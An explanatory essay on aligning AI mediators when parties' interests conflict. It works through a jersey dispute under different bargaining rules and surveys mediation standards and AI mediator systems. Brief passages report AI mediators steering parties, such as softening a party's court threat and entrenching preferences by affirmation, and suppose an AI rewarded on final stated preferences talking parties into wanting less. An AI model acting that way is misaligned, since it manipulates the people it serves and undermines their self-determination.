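# What an AI mediator should be aligned to when the parties' interests conflict

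## What a mediator does and what it means to align an AI one

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to decide for them. Separating couples use mediators, as do landlords and tenants, employers and staff, and companies in contract disputes. An AI mediator is a software system that has the same role. Developers build most AI systems to do what the user wants. An AI mediator has at least two users who want different things, so its developer has to choose a different aim for it.

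### How mediation works

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, paid people to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a language model playing the buyer. The buyer ordered the jersey online for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has already posted a bad review of the other, so they are now arguing about the refund, both reviews and who should apologise.

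"Full refund" and "no refund" are positions, the demands each side states. Interests are the reasons behind them. A seller who refuses a refund wants to keep the money, but may also worry about what future customers will read. The positions on the refund conflict directly, but the parties' interests sometimes leave room for a trade. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance. On average, sellers gave about 39 points to avoiding the refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review taken down. The buyer's preferences were fixed, with 57 points for the refund and only 14 for keeping the review up. If the buyer gets the refund and the seller gets the review removed, they have about 87 points between them on these issues, compared with about 53 if the seller keeps the money and the review stays up. Negotiation researchers call the value created by such trades joint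 gains, and finding them is a large part of a mediator's work.

Parties are often unwilling to reveal their priorities in front of each other, so the mediator can meet each side alone, in a private session known as a caucus, and ask what it needs and what it would give up. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2021), considers these private talks useful in its *Notes on Mediation*, but expects the mediator to tell the other side that they are taking place. Practice varies on whether the mediator may share what a party says in them. UNCITRAL describes an arrangement in which the mediator may pass on the substance if that is likely to help, unless the party has asked for secrecy. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) instead forbid the mediator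 to pass on anything without the speaker's consent.

A mediation that ends without agreement has reached an impasse. In one of the conversations that Hale and Gratch recorded, a human mediator asked whether the seller would give a refund if the buyer sent the jersey back. Both were willing, but they then fell out over the reviews and the apology, and the buyer walked away. Whether an impasse is a bad ending depends on each party's walk-away value, which is what that party can expect without an agreement. For someone with a strong legal claim, this may be a good deal of money, less the cost, delay and risk of going to court. A party who knows its walk-away value has no reason to accept less. UNCITRAL lists a party's departure among the ordinary ways a mediation can end, along with a mediator's declaration that further effort is not justified.

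An arbitrator is also a neutral third party but, unlike a mediator, "makes a decision", according to UNCTAD's *E-Commerce and Development Report 2003* (2003). That decision normally binds the parties, who agreed beforehand to accept it. A judge also decides, but doesn't need the defendant's agreement. Arbitrators and judges both ask who is in the right under the contract or the law, while a mediator can leave that question open if the parties can accept the terms of a settlement.

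A mediator can easily cross into arbitration, as a case described in the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *AI Mediation* illustrates. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a terminated lease, who would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. He kept the number secret and asked both sides to accept it if their talks failed. They agreed, went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000. The settlement was voluntary, but the fallback was closer to arbitration. It also replaced both sides' walk-away values, because an impasse would have led to ChatGPT's figure instead of court.

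A mediator should follow two principles, neutrality and self-determination. Neutrality means that the mediator has no stake in the result and favours neither side. It does not require equal time, and UNCITRAL notes that a mediator may need to spend longer with one party. Self-determination means that the parties, not the mediator, decide freely whether and how to settle. The *Model Standards* require this choice to be informed as well as free, apply it to the process as well as the outcome, and forbid mediators to undermine it for the sake of "higher settlement rates". The two principles can conflict. Explaining an offer to a party who has not understood it makes that party's choice better informed, but it may also lose the other side a favourable deal.

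Mediators have long disagreed about how much to intervene. In facilitative mediation, the mediator helps the parties talk and find their own terms without giving a view on the merits. In evaluative mediation, the mediator assesses claims, predicts court results or recommends terms. The law professor Leonard Riskin made this contrast one axis of a well-known grid of mediators' styles.

### What AI mediators do

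Online dispute resolution (ODR) uses software to handle disputes, with or without a human third party. Rule (2026), in *AI and Online Dispute Resolution*, defines it more loosely as any use of information and communications technology to help parties resolve their disputes. UNCITRAL's procedure for ODR goes from negotiation to mediation and then, if needed, to arbitration. Few cases may need arbitration. Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) report in *LLMediator* that 70% of cases settle on a platform used with Quebec's consumer protection authority, 45% in negotiation and 25% in mediation.

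Automated mediators predate today's chatbots. Chalamish and Kraus (2010) built *AutoMed*, which asked negotiators for their preferences, monitored the bargaining and proposed solutions. Language models have made it much easier to work with what disputants write in their own words, so AI mediators can now do more.

The lightest intervention is to flag hostile wording. OurFamilyWizard is an app that separated parents use to message each other. Its *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* describes one tool that marks language in a draft that is likely to raise tension, and another that offers a calmer version. Only the writer sees the flag, and they can ignore it. Vertin, in *AI in Mediation*, considers this consistent with self-determination, since each parent still chooses what to send.

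Other systems decide when to step in. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a small model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversation after each message and rated from one to ten whether the mediator should intervene. Its instructions listed reasons to do so: personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, a request from a party, or "unreasonable demands" that the other side could not possibly meet. Deciding that a demand is unreasonable comes close to judging the merits of the dispute. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message and sent it to both sides. Writing and sending messages is a further function, and it does not have to be automatic. LLMediator, a 2023 prototype that Westermann and colleagues built on GPT-4, can post messages itself or draft them for a human mediator to edit or discard.

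An AI mediator can also propose terms. Adri, a commercial product from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, interviews each side separately by chat and then makes the first settlement proposal, which the parties vote on. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) explains that each side sees how the other voted but not the reasons given to Adri, which makes the feedback a kind of written caucus. The process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days, and the company recommends it for two-party disputes under $25,000. The founder, Renee Jackson, told Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that Adri does no legal analysis and does not estimate how a case would go in court. Adri therefore fits neither the facilitative nor the evaluative model neatly. It recommends terms, as an evaluative mediator might, but offers no view on whose claim is stronger. It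 also recommends terms from the outset, whereas UNCITRAL has mediators do so if the parties request it.

The remaining function is to draft a joint text. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements which a group with differing political opinions might endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Participants write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model generates candidate group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in a ranked-choice election. Participants see the winning statement, criticise it, and get a revised version. Unlike the parties to a dispute over a lease, they don't give up money or a legal claim, but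 the drafting problem is similar because several people must agree on one text and each is free to refuse it.

### Aligned to whom?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) observed that researchers tend to picture either a system with a single user whose preferences it should learn, or one that must avoid catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Miller pointed to the many cases in between, such as a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. A mediator is an especially sharp case, since it serves a few identifiable people who have come to it because what they want is incompatible.

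Neither of the usual views of alignment helps much here. The first is alignment to humanity. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), any values that apply universally, such as justice or welfare, are necessarily too abstract to serve as working objectives. In the jersey dispute, for example, the buyer and seller can both appeal to fairness and mean opposite things by it.

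The single-user picture fails for a different reason. Some AI agents do handle disputes for one side, such as Pine AI, which argues with companies over the phone about its customers' bills. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) treats the central difficulty for such an agent as staying loyal to its principal, the person it represents, while the other party probes, flatters and applies pressure. That aim is clear, though hard to achieve, but a mediator cannot adopt it because the other party is also its principal. Even the technical format assumes one user. The interfaces tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) have a single slot for user input, so a developer with several users has to put all their messages into it, each labelled with a name. Better formats would help a model keep track of who said what, but not decide whose wishes should give way, which *Trustworthy Agentic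 AI* (2026) classes as a normative choice about governance, not a purely technical one.

An AI mediator's target is what it is built, trained or instructed to bring about. There are three main proposals for what that target should be. The mediator could look for the deal that best satisfies the parties' stated preferences. It could aim for a fair outcome, and so avoid terms that wrong one side even if both would accept them. Or it could aim for settlement, meaning any deal the parties accept, regardless of its terms.

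Developers do not always state explicitly what an AI mediator should aim for. Its training, its instructions and the measure of its success can each set a target, and these targets may differ.

The Habermas Machine favours statements that people are likely to endorse because its model for predicting rankings was trained on rankings from earlier participants. The rule for combining the rankings also matters. Tessler and colleagues recall that an earlier version was tested with several rules, from one that weighed everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissenting participant. A designer who swaps one for the other changes whose objections count, and the participants might never notice.

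Instructions are easier to inspect, at least when they are published. Hale and Gratch instructed their model to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". Westermann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make messages less confrontational and "more encouraging for an amicable settlement". One of their test messages, about a water leak, ended with "Fix it or I will see you in court!" In GPT-4's version, the writer hoped for a solution "before considering legal action". This is politer and probably more likely to get a constructive reply, but it weakens the threat of court, which was part of the writer's bargaining position. The writer can still send the original in LLMediator, but a tool that appears only to correct tone was also working towards settlement, as instructed.

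The measure of success may be the least visible of the three. Hale and Gratch counted how many disputes ended in impasse and how many points each side scored. They gave both sides zero if either walked away, so any deal scored at least as well as an impasse. That simplification is reasonable in a role-play, but a real claimant with a good case may do better by leaving. The study's human mediators also earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, and it ranged from $1.50 to $3.00 depending on how much of the possible joint gain the deal captured. The *Model Standards* advise mediators against fees that depend on the result. An AI mediator collects no fee, but it has much the same incentive if its developer keeps whichever version scores best on such a scale.

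## How the target changes the deal: one dispute worked through

The jersey dispute is small enough to score every deal the parties could make, so it is easy to see where the possible targets lead to different deals. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes the research corpus the dispute comes from, which contains thousands of text-chat disputes involving people from more than 75 countries. Working with an expert in dispute resolution, the researchers designed the scenario to make people angry and have them argue over facts.

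The buyer and seller read different accounts of the same sale. In the buyer's account, the website clearly offered a replica Kobe Bryant jersey for $75, and the seller deleted Bryant's name after the buyer complained. In the seller's account, the website clearly offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey with no specific player, and another seller has already had trouble with this customer. The accounts can't both be true, and the researchers never settled which is.

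### Scoring the deals

The refund can be full, partial or nothing, each review can stay up or come down, and each side can apologise or not. That makes 48 possible deals. Each side's score for a deal is

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

where w is how many of its 100 points the party put on an issue and ℓ is how far the deal gives the party what it wanted there, from 0 to 1. Most issues are all or nothing, but a partial refund counts as half for both sides. The weights below come from Hale and Gratch, who gave their simulated buyer the averages from the earlier corpus.

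| Issue | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for getting it | 38.9 for refusing it |
| Buyer's review | 14 for keeping it up | 30.3 for removing it |
| Seller's review | 16 for removing it | 15.7 for keeping it up |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 15.1 |

If the seller gives a full refund, both reviews are removed and each side apologises, the buyer scores 57 + 16 + 13 = 86 and the seller scores 30.3 + 15.1 = 45.4. Neither side loses points by apologising, so each deal below includes both apologies.

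| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 | 3,904 | 45.4 |
| Full refund, only buyer's review removed | 70 | 61.1 | 131.1 | 4,277 | 61.1 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 57.5 | 64.85 | 122.35 | 3,729 | 57.5 |
| Full refund, only seller's review removed | 100 | 15.1 | 115.1 | 1,510 | 15.1 |
| No refund, only buyer's review removed | 13 | 100 | 113 | 1,300 | 13 |

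A mediator told to satisfy the parties' stated preferences still needs a rule for ranking these pairs of scores. The sum rule ranks deals by the sum of the two scores. The Nash product ranks them by the product of the two parties' gains over walking away. Hale and Gratch scored walking away as zero, so each party's gain here equals its score. The highest-minimum rule, or maximin, ranks deals by the lower of the two scores.

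The sum is highest when both reviews come down. The Nash product and the lower score are both highest when the seller's review stays up. The two deals differ only on that review. Removing it was worth 16 points to the buyer, and keeping it was worth 15.7 to the average seller. A mediator that maximises total value would therefore give the buyer, who is already ahead, another 16 points and take 15.7 from the seller, for a total gain of 0.3. The data aren't precise enough to support a distinction that small. Sellers' points on this issue had a standard deviation of 10.4, and when sellers restated their priorities afterwards, the correlation with their earlier rankings was only 0.58. Deliberate misreporting would add more error.

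Making the scores as equal as possible is a different aim from raising the lower one. If the buyer gets a full refund and removes the bad review, the seller could narrow the gap by refusing to apologise. The buyer's score would fall from 70 to 57, while the seller's would stay at 61.1. None of the 48 deals has a smaller gap, but the refusal helps neither party.

If refunds could be set in smaller steps, a better kind of equality would be possible. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* describes a method in which each party spreads 100 points over the disputed issues. A mediator or a computer then allocates the issues, splitting at most one, to give both parties the same number of points. In the jersey dispute, the seller would keep the review up and refund about $68 of the $75. Each side would then get 64.7 points, assuming every dollar of the refund counts equally.

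A mediator that aims only for settlement has no basis for ranking the deals. With walk-away values of zero, 44 of the 48 deals leave both sides better off than an impasse, including one that gives the buyer 13 points and the seller 100, and another that gives the buyer 100 and the seller 15.1. If the developer measures only whether the parties agree, the mediator scores the same with either deal, so the terms may depend on which party tires first.

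This wide range depends on what each party gets by walking away. In the original KODIS sessions, each party received $0.70 of a possible $3 bonus after an impasse, and that $0.70 is worth about 23 points. With that payment, 32 deals rather than 44 are better than an impasse for both sides. In one conversation that Hale and colleagues print, the seller's final offer was to remove both reviews, with no refund and no apologies. A buyer with the average weights would score only 16 points from that offer and earn more by refusing, but a mediator aiming for settlement would still have a reason to press the buyer to accept. Both parties had the same walk-away payment in these sessions, whereas in real disputes one side often has more to fall back on.

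The formula itself is limited because it treats the issues as independent. It gives the buyer 13 points for the seller's apology even when the seller's review, which calls the buyer a "fraud", stays up. Many people would consider that apology worthless. If the buyer does, the buyer's score for a full refund with only the buyer's review removed drops to 57. The Nash product is then highest for a full refund with both reviews removed, and the lower of the two parties' scores is highest for a partial refund with both removed. The points don't show whether the buyer values the apology in that case, so a mediator would have to ask.

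The formula also covers only the listed issues. According to the buyer's instructions, the buyer first asked for the correct jersey, but none of the 48 deals includes sending one.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

Adding 86 to 45.4 assumes that a point means the same for the buyer as for the seller. But each side had 100 points to allocate, however much it cared about the dispute. The points therefore show that the buyer cares more about the refund than about the apology, but not whether a buyer with a terminally ill nephew cares more about the refund than the owner of a successful shop does.

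Suppose that a seller's point really represented twice as much as a buyer's. The sum rule would then favour no refund with only the buyer's review removed, so the seller would win on every issue and the buyer would get just an apology. The highest-minimum rule would instead favour a full refund with both reviews removed, because the seller would now look better off. The deal with the highest Nash product would stay the same, since doubling one side's scores doubles every product.

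Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, designed the rule to work without a common scale for comparing people's gains. In one example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the numbers supplied, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. That would look lopsided if the units were the same, but Nash treats each person's scale as arbitrary. The rule sets no agreement at zero for each person and uses only the ratios between that person's own gains.

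Nash derived the product from three further conditions. The parties should not accept a deal if another would make both better off. If the set of possible deals is symmetrical between them, they should gain equally. And if they would choose a particular deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. The jersey scores show how the proof works. Dividing the buyer's scores by 70 and the seller's by 61.1 gives each side a score of 1 for a full refund with only the buyer's review removed. No deal then totals more than 2, and the next highest, with both reviews removed, totals 1.97. Nash then encloses all the possible deals in a larger, symmetrical set, where the first two conditions require the deal that gives each side 1. By the third condition, the parties should still choose that deal from the original set.

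Calling the result fair requires a further argument. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and asked what each should expect from the bargain. Disputants who are shouting at each other about a jersey don't fit these assumptions well.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes rules that require the two parties' numbers to be comparable, such as adding gains or equalising them, from the Nash rule, which does not. Rescaling either party's numbers does not change the Nash outcome, and Rachmilevitch sees a principle of justice in this, since a person's share does not depend on how intensely the other side wants the thing. This protects a party who makes little fuss from one who claims to care enormously, but it gives no extra weight to a party who really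 does have much more at stake.

Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether such comparisons are possible. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore 2009) opens with Jeremy Bentham's complaint that adding up different people's happiness is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Binmore replies that without any comparison, rational ethics would have little or no content. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi 1955) defends a weighted sum of individual utilities as the measure of social welfare. Harsanyi holds that the extent to which the weights rest on fact or on value judgments depends on how much information is available about the individuals. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues that social choice can do without comparisons in a narrow sense, but that a broader version of the claim that it needs them survives.

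Even if points measured perfectly how much each side cares, a mediator given only the points would not know why. The buyer's 57 points might reflect need, taste or a belief about what the seller advertised. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* separates these reasons by asking people how to divide 12 grapefruit justly between Jones and Smith, who differ only in how many they need, how nutritious they think grapefruit are, or how much they like them. *On dividing justly* (1984) uses ethical judgments as evidence on utilitarianism, maximin and bargaining rules, and examines how far the same three differences can account for unequal shares.

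### Total welfare with limits on harm

AI developers face the same choice of rule when they train one model on many people's preferences. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that combine groups' preferences using welfare or bargaining formulas, including a version of Nash's. It finds that these methods can reduce one group's dominance, but that a model's behaviour depends heavily on which formula its developers choose.

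Developers can also end up with a rule they never chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a model on their pooled choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that if the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on each person is the same as if someone picked a rater at random for every question and followed that rater's choice. The result relies on a simplified model of preferences, but it suggests that a mediator built this way starts with a way of weighing people's wishes that comes from raters who have no part in the dispute.

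Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a set floor. A developer can set floors for groups in the same way. In the jersey dispute, any floor between 46 and 61 points rules out a full refund with both reviews removed, because the seller would get only 45.4. Of the remaining deals, a full refund with only the buyer's review removed has the highest total, 131.1 points. The floor therefore lowers the total by 0.3 points and gives the seller nearly 16 more.

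They also prove that imposing a floor amounts to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. In this case, weighting the seller's points 2% more than the buyer's is enough to change the result. At about 47% more, the sum rule would give no refund at all, so a developer who sets weights directly needs to choose them carefully.

The researchers tested floors on several sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. When they maximised total welfare without a floor, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of the reduction came from protecting the preferences of a small number of people.

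Each party to a mediation can refuse a deal, unlike people affected by a chatbot's general behaviour, who have no veto over it. Each therefore already has a floor, the value of walking away, which it can judge on its own scale. Setting a higher floor, such as 50 points for each side, brings back the problem of comparing value across the parties' scales. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors.

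### What the preferences leave out

The weights are the same whether or not the seller advertised a Bryant jersey, so a mediator that uses only the weights would recommend the same deal to an honest seller and a dishonest one, even with a floor or a different formula. To judge the merits, it would need evidence such as the order confirmation or an archived copy of the web page.

If the evidence supports the buyer, a deal that strictly followed the merits would give the buyer a full refund and an apology, remove the seller's review and leave the buyer's up. The buyer would score 100 and the seller zero. If the evidence supported the seller, the scores would be reversed. Either way, the losing party would gain nothing over walking away and so would have no reason to accept. A mediator would have to persuade them, perhaps by pointing out that a court would probably agree with the other side.

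A partial refund is wrong whichever party's account of the sale is true, because the buyer is owed the whole $75 if the seller advertised a Bryant jersey and nothing otherwise. Splitting the money makes more sense when nobody can establish the facts, or when establishing them would cost more than the jersey.

The merits also matter to people outside the dispute. The three outcomes with the highest totals in the table all require the buyer to take down the bad review. If the seller did mislead the buyer, future customers would lose an accurate warning, and the totals don't count that loss because those customers had no points to allocate.

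## The case for serving what the parties say they want

A mediator who follows the parties' preferences may never find out who was right about the jersey. Supporters of self-determination don't consider this a fault, because they think the dispute belongs to the buyer and seller, who are free to drop the question. A buyer with a good claim to $75 may care more about getting an apology and ending the argument, and the buyer, not the mediator, has to live with the result.

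The parties also know more about their own lives than a mediator can learn in a short conversation. The buyer knows how much the nephew still wants the jersey, and the seller knows how much a bad review would hurt business. All 164 sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment read the same instructions, yet they wanted different things. The points they assigned to avoiding the refund had a standard deviation of 20.4, more than half the average. A mediator that treated every seller as average would have misjudged many of them.

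The remaining argument is about legitimacy. A judge's order has the force of law, and the judge usually has to give reasons and can be appealed. A mediated settlement rests only on the parties' consent, so a mediator who steers them towards a result the mediator prefers is acting as a judge in private, without a judge's checks. Professional codes do little to prevent this. Two mediators who discuss the codes in the American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* concede that they may be a roadmap "without any teeth". With an AI mediator, one developer's idea of a good result could shape thousands of settlements.

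### What mediators' standards require

Under the *Model Standards* of the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, parties can exercise self-determination when they choose a mediator, design the process, agree on terms or leave. Their choices should be informed. A mediator can't guarantee that, but should, where appropriate, make the parties aware that consulting other professionals is important. Mediators must not undermine self-determination, whether for their own motives or because of outside pressure, including pressure from organisations that provide mediation. For an AI mediator, that would include pressure from the company that runs it.

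The *Model Standards* now put less emphasis on settlement than they once did. An earlier version described mediation as promoting "voluntary agreement (or 'self-determination')", as if the two were the same. The 2005 text refers instead to voluntary decision making and includes agreement among mediation's purposes only "when desired". A party who walks out exercises self-determination as much as one who signs. The 2005 text is still current, although the American Arbitration Association reports that a joint committee of the drafting organisations is assessing it.

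Newer guidance for family mediators, the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), separates informed decision-making from self-determination, since a spouse can sign willingly without understanding the pension they are giving up. Mediators must tell the parties that they can reject any proposal, including the mediator's own, and should offer them time to reflect before signing. They should also obtain the parties' informed consent to the mediator's use of technology, including AI. The drafters expected the American Bar Association (ABA) House of Delegates to consider the standards in February 2026, but the ABA's *Daily Journal* (2026) does not list them among that meeting's actions.

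A mediator can respect a party's choice without promoting that party's interests. In October 2025 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers who mediate not to tell a party that a settlement is in its best interest, because the party might mistake the mediator for its own lawyer. The committee described the job as helping the parties resolve their dispute, "regardless of where the interest of the party may lie". Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, objects that this reduces a mediator to a "dispute settlement functionary". Waldman had always understood the job as helping both sides do better than they would if a court decided. But an AI mediator with that aim would have to judge what is good for each party, and supporters of self-determination want to leave that judgment to the parties.

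### Aiming at no outcome at all

In a stricter version of the position, the mediator doesn't aim for any outcome, not even the one that best fits the parties' preferences. Robert A. Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger set out this version in 1994 as transformative mediation. Bush and Folger (2014) recall that they wanted to raise concerns about how mediation was developing, and that they based their critique of problem-solving mediation on research into what mediators actually did.

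According to the theory of transformative mediation, conflict leaves people feeling weak and self-absorbed, and each side's behaviour then makes the other side worse. A transformative mediator looks for openings to reverse this by helping the parties become clearer and more able to decide (empowerment) and more able to hear each other (recognition). Bush and Folger (2005), in *The Promise of Mediation*, describe even facilitative mediators as working to produce a settlement.

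A transformative mediator in the jersey dispute would not suggest trading the refund for the review. In the conversation where the buyer walked away, the seller complained that the buyer had posted a bad review without contacting them first. The mediator might have invited the seller to say more about that, then asked whether the buyer wanted to respond. If they had come to understand each other and still decided to stop, the mediation would have succeeded even without an agreement.

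This still gives the mediator a goal, which the parties may not share. Some buyers just want their $75 back. Supporters reply that people in conflict want to escape a destructive interaction more than anything else, including favourable terms. This is more plausible for separated parents or colleagues than for two strangers who will never trade again. The approach is also hard to automate, because a developer would need some way to measure empowerment and recognition. A system that scored well by producing warm language might only teach people to sound reconciled.

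In *The Pull of Unbiased AI Mediators* (2019), Draper made a related proposal for software. Draper worried that online dispute resolution systems calibrated on past outcomes would repeat the biases in those outcomes, and do so faster. Draper argued that developers should instead specify how an AI mediator communicates and let the parties reach any lawful result they all accept. The mediator would rely on "pull" communication, which means building on points of agreement, seeking information and drawing each party in. It would look for conflicts between the parties' draft terms and ask about them. It might ask someone to expand on a comment, or ask, "Is there a way that B could be incorporated into A?"

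Draper runs Trokt, the platform in the example, and presents a design without any results from disputes. As research on pull communication, Draper cites two works by one writer on negotiation, and one of them is a handbook for architects. The sample questions also affect the outcome. In Draper's example the parties have already agreed on A, so asking how B could fit into A protects the existing agreement and leaves whoever proposed B to adapt. A mediator could just as well ask whether A still makes sense given B.

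An AI can bring in its own standard even when it is told not to suggest outcomes. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system built with GPT-4o that prepares one party at a time for mediation. The system was instructed to ask questions and avoid suggesting specific outcomes. When one user objected to dusting and vacuuming, the AI called the objection reasonable but advised pairing it with a chore the user was willing to do, "so it still feels fair overall". The advice was sensible, but the user had not mentioned fairness.

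### When preferences change

A mediator that serves stated preferences has to decide which statement to follow when a party's statements differ. The correlation between sellers' earlier and later rankings was 0.58, close to the 0.6 that results when a seller swaps first place with second and third with fourth.

If the average seller's points for the refund and the buyer's review were swapped, the Nash rule would still select a full refund with only the buyer's review removed. But if the points for the refund rose by ten, to about 49, and those for the other issues shrank in proportion, the rule would select a partial refund with both reviews removed. Ten points is half the standard deviation among sellers.

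Some of the change is probably noise, since the sellers were playing a role and had no long-held views about the jersey. Some sellers may have learned something, perhaps that a public accusation bothered them more than losing the sale. Others may have decided that whatever they failed to get had never mattered much. A single correlation can't distinguish these explanations. A mediator should follow the later answer if the seller has learned something, but perhaps not if the seller has only been worn down.

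The mediator may also cause the change. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator and 18 to a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes. The students rated the importance of each issue from one to five before and after. Ratings rose by an average of 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators. The AI affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators, and Bergen and Kraus suspect that this made the students more entrenched. The result is a reason for caution, but it is tentative because the samples were small and Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the difference in importance ratings.

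An AI mediator could also talk the parties into wanting less. If its developer rewards it for satisfying whatever they say they want at the end, it can score well by doing so. Mamo (2024) goes further and proposes a "constructive view" of self-determination, in which mediation helps to form the parties who take part in it. If that is right, developers can't avoid the problem by measuring preferences more carefully, because some preferences don't exist until the mediator asks about them.

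### What people hide or don't yet know

The seller who complained that the buyer had never got in touch seems to have wanted respect, or at least a chance to put things right. None of the four issues in the experiment covered that, so a mediator that looked only at the seller's points would have missed it, even though the seller raised it openly.

Other interests are harder to admit. Rowe (2026), in *Comparing a Human Mediator with a Mediationbot in Discernment*, mentions status, fear, guilt and not wanting to look weak. People seldom list such interests clearly. They contradict themselves, return to a subject they claimed not to care about, or don't yet know what they want. They may also censor themselves with a bot, especially on a system their employer controls. This is plausible, but the paper is a draft that an AI wrote with Rowe's assistance, and it includes no data. Some people might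 instead find a machine easier to confide in.

Bergen and Kraus found that their AI system estimated what students wanted with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. That is an impressive result, but few people are ashamed of their views on quiet hours, while an employee who feels humiliated by a manager has far more reason to hide it.

### Why exaggeration pays

Parties also misstate what they want to get a better deal. Waldman explains that American ethics rules allow a party's lawyer to call an offer final when it isn't, because negotiators expect such claims and discount them. A mediator may pass the claim on, but one who knows it is false must not lend it credibility. A formula that takes each side's points at face value does not discount them for bluffing.

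Suppose the jersey seller reports 50 points for refusing the refund, 30 for removing the buyer's review, 10 for keeping the seller's own review up and 10 for an apology. The table shows the deal the Nash rule would select after this report and some others. The scores are based on the parties' true preferences, and every deal includes both apologies.

| What the parties report | Deal selected | Buyer's true score | Seller's true score |
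|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Full refund, only buyer's review removed | 70 | 61.1 |
| Seller reports 50, 30, 10 and 10 | Partial refund, both reviews removed | 57.5 | 64.85 |
| Seller reports 85, 10, 0 and 5 | No refund, only seller's review removed | 43 | 54 |
| Seller reports 50, 30, 10 and 10; buyer exaggerates too | Full refund, only buyer's review removed | 70 | 61.1 |

With the moderate lie, the seller gains 3.75 points and the buyer loses 12.5. The mediator would struggle to detect it, since many honest sellers care as much about the refund as the lying seller claims to. A cruder lie backfires, because a seller who claims to care about little except the refund gets the refund but gives up the review. In the last row, the buyer reports 75 points for the refund, 10 for removing the seller's review, 10 for an apology and 5 for keeping the buyer's own review up. The two exaggerations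 happen to cancel out, so a party loses by staying honest when the other exaggerates.

The sum rule, which gives each issue to whoever reports more points for it, is even easier to exploit. A seller who knew the buyer's points could report one more on each contested issue (58 for the refund, 15 for the buyer's review and 17 for the seller's), put the remaining 10 on an apology, and win everything. The seller's true score would rise from 45.4 to 100, and the buyer's would fall from 86 to 13. Most sellers won't know the buyer's points, but a shop that handles many similar disputes could make a good guess.

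### The Myerson and Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can solve this problem in general. Their theorem is about one seller, one buyer and one object. Each party knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and the ranges of possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet four requirements at once: a sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, both parties are willing to take part, both do best by being honest, and no outsider has to contribute money.

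For example, suppose a used bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. If the price depends on what they report, the seller has a reason to claim it is worth more than $40, and the buyer has a reason to claim it is worth less than $70. A mediator could remove both temptations by paying the seller the buyer's value, $70, and charging the buyer the seller's value, $40. Neither could then improve the price by lying, but someone else would have to supply the missing $30. The theorem shows that every procedure requires outside money, misses some worthwhile sales, gives someone a reason to lie or leaves someone better off staying away.

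The loss need not be large. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure without outside money produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. This prevents many worthwhile sales, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties still get, on average, about 84% of the total benefit available.

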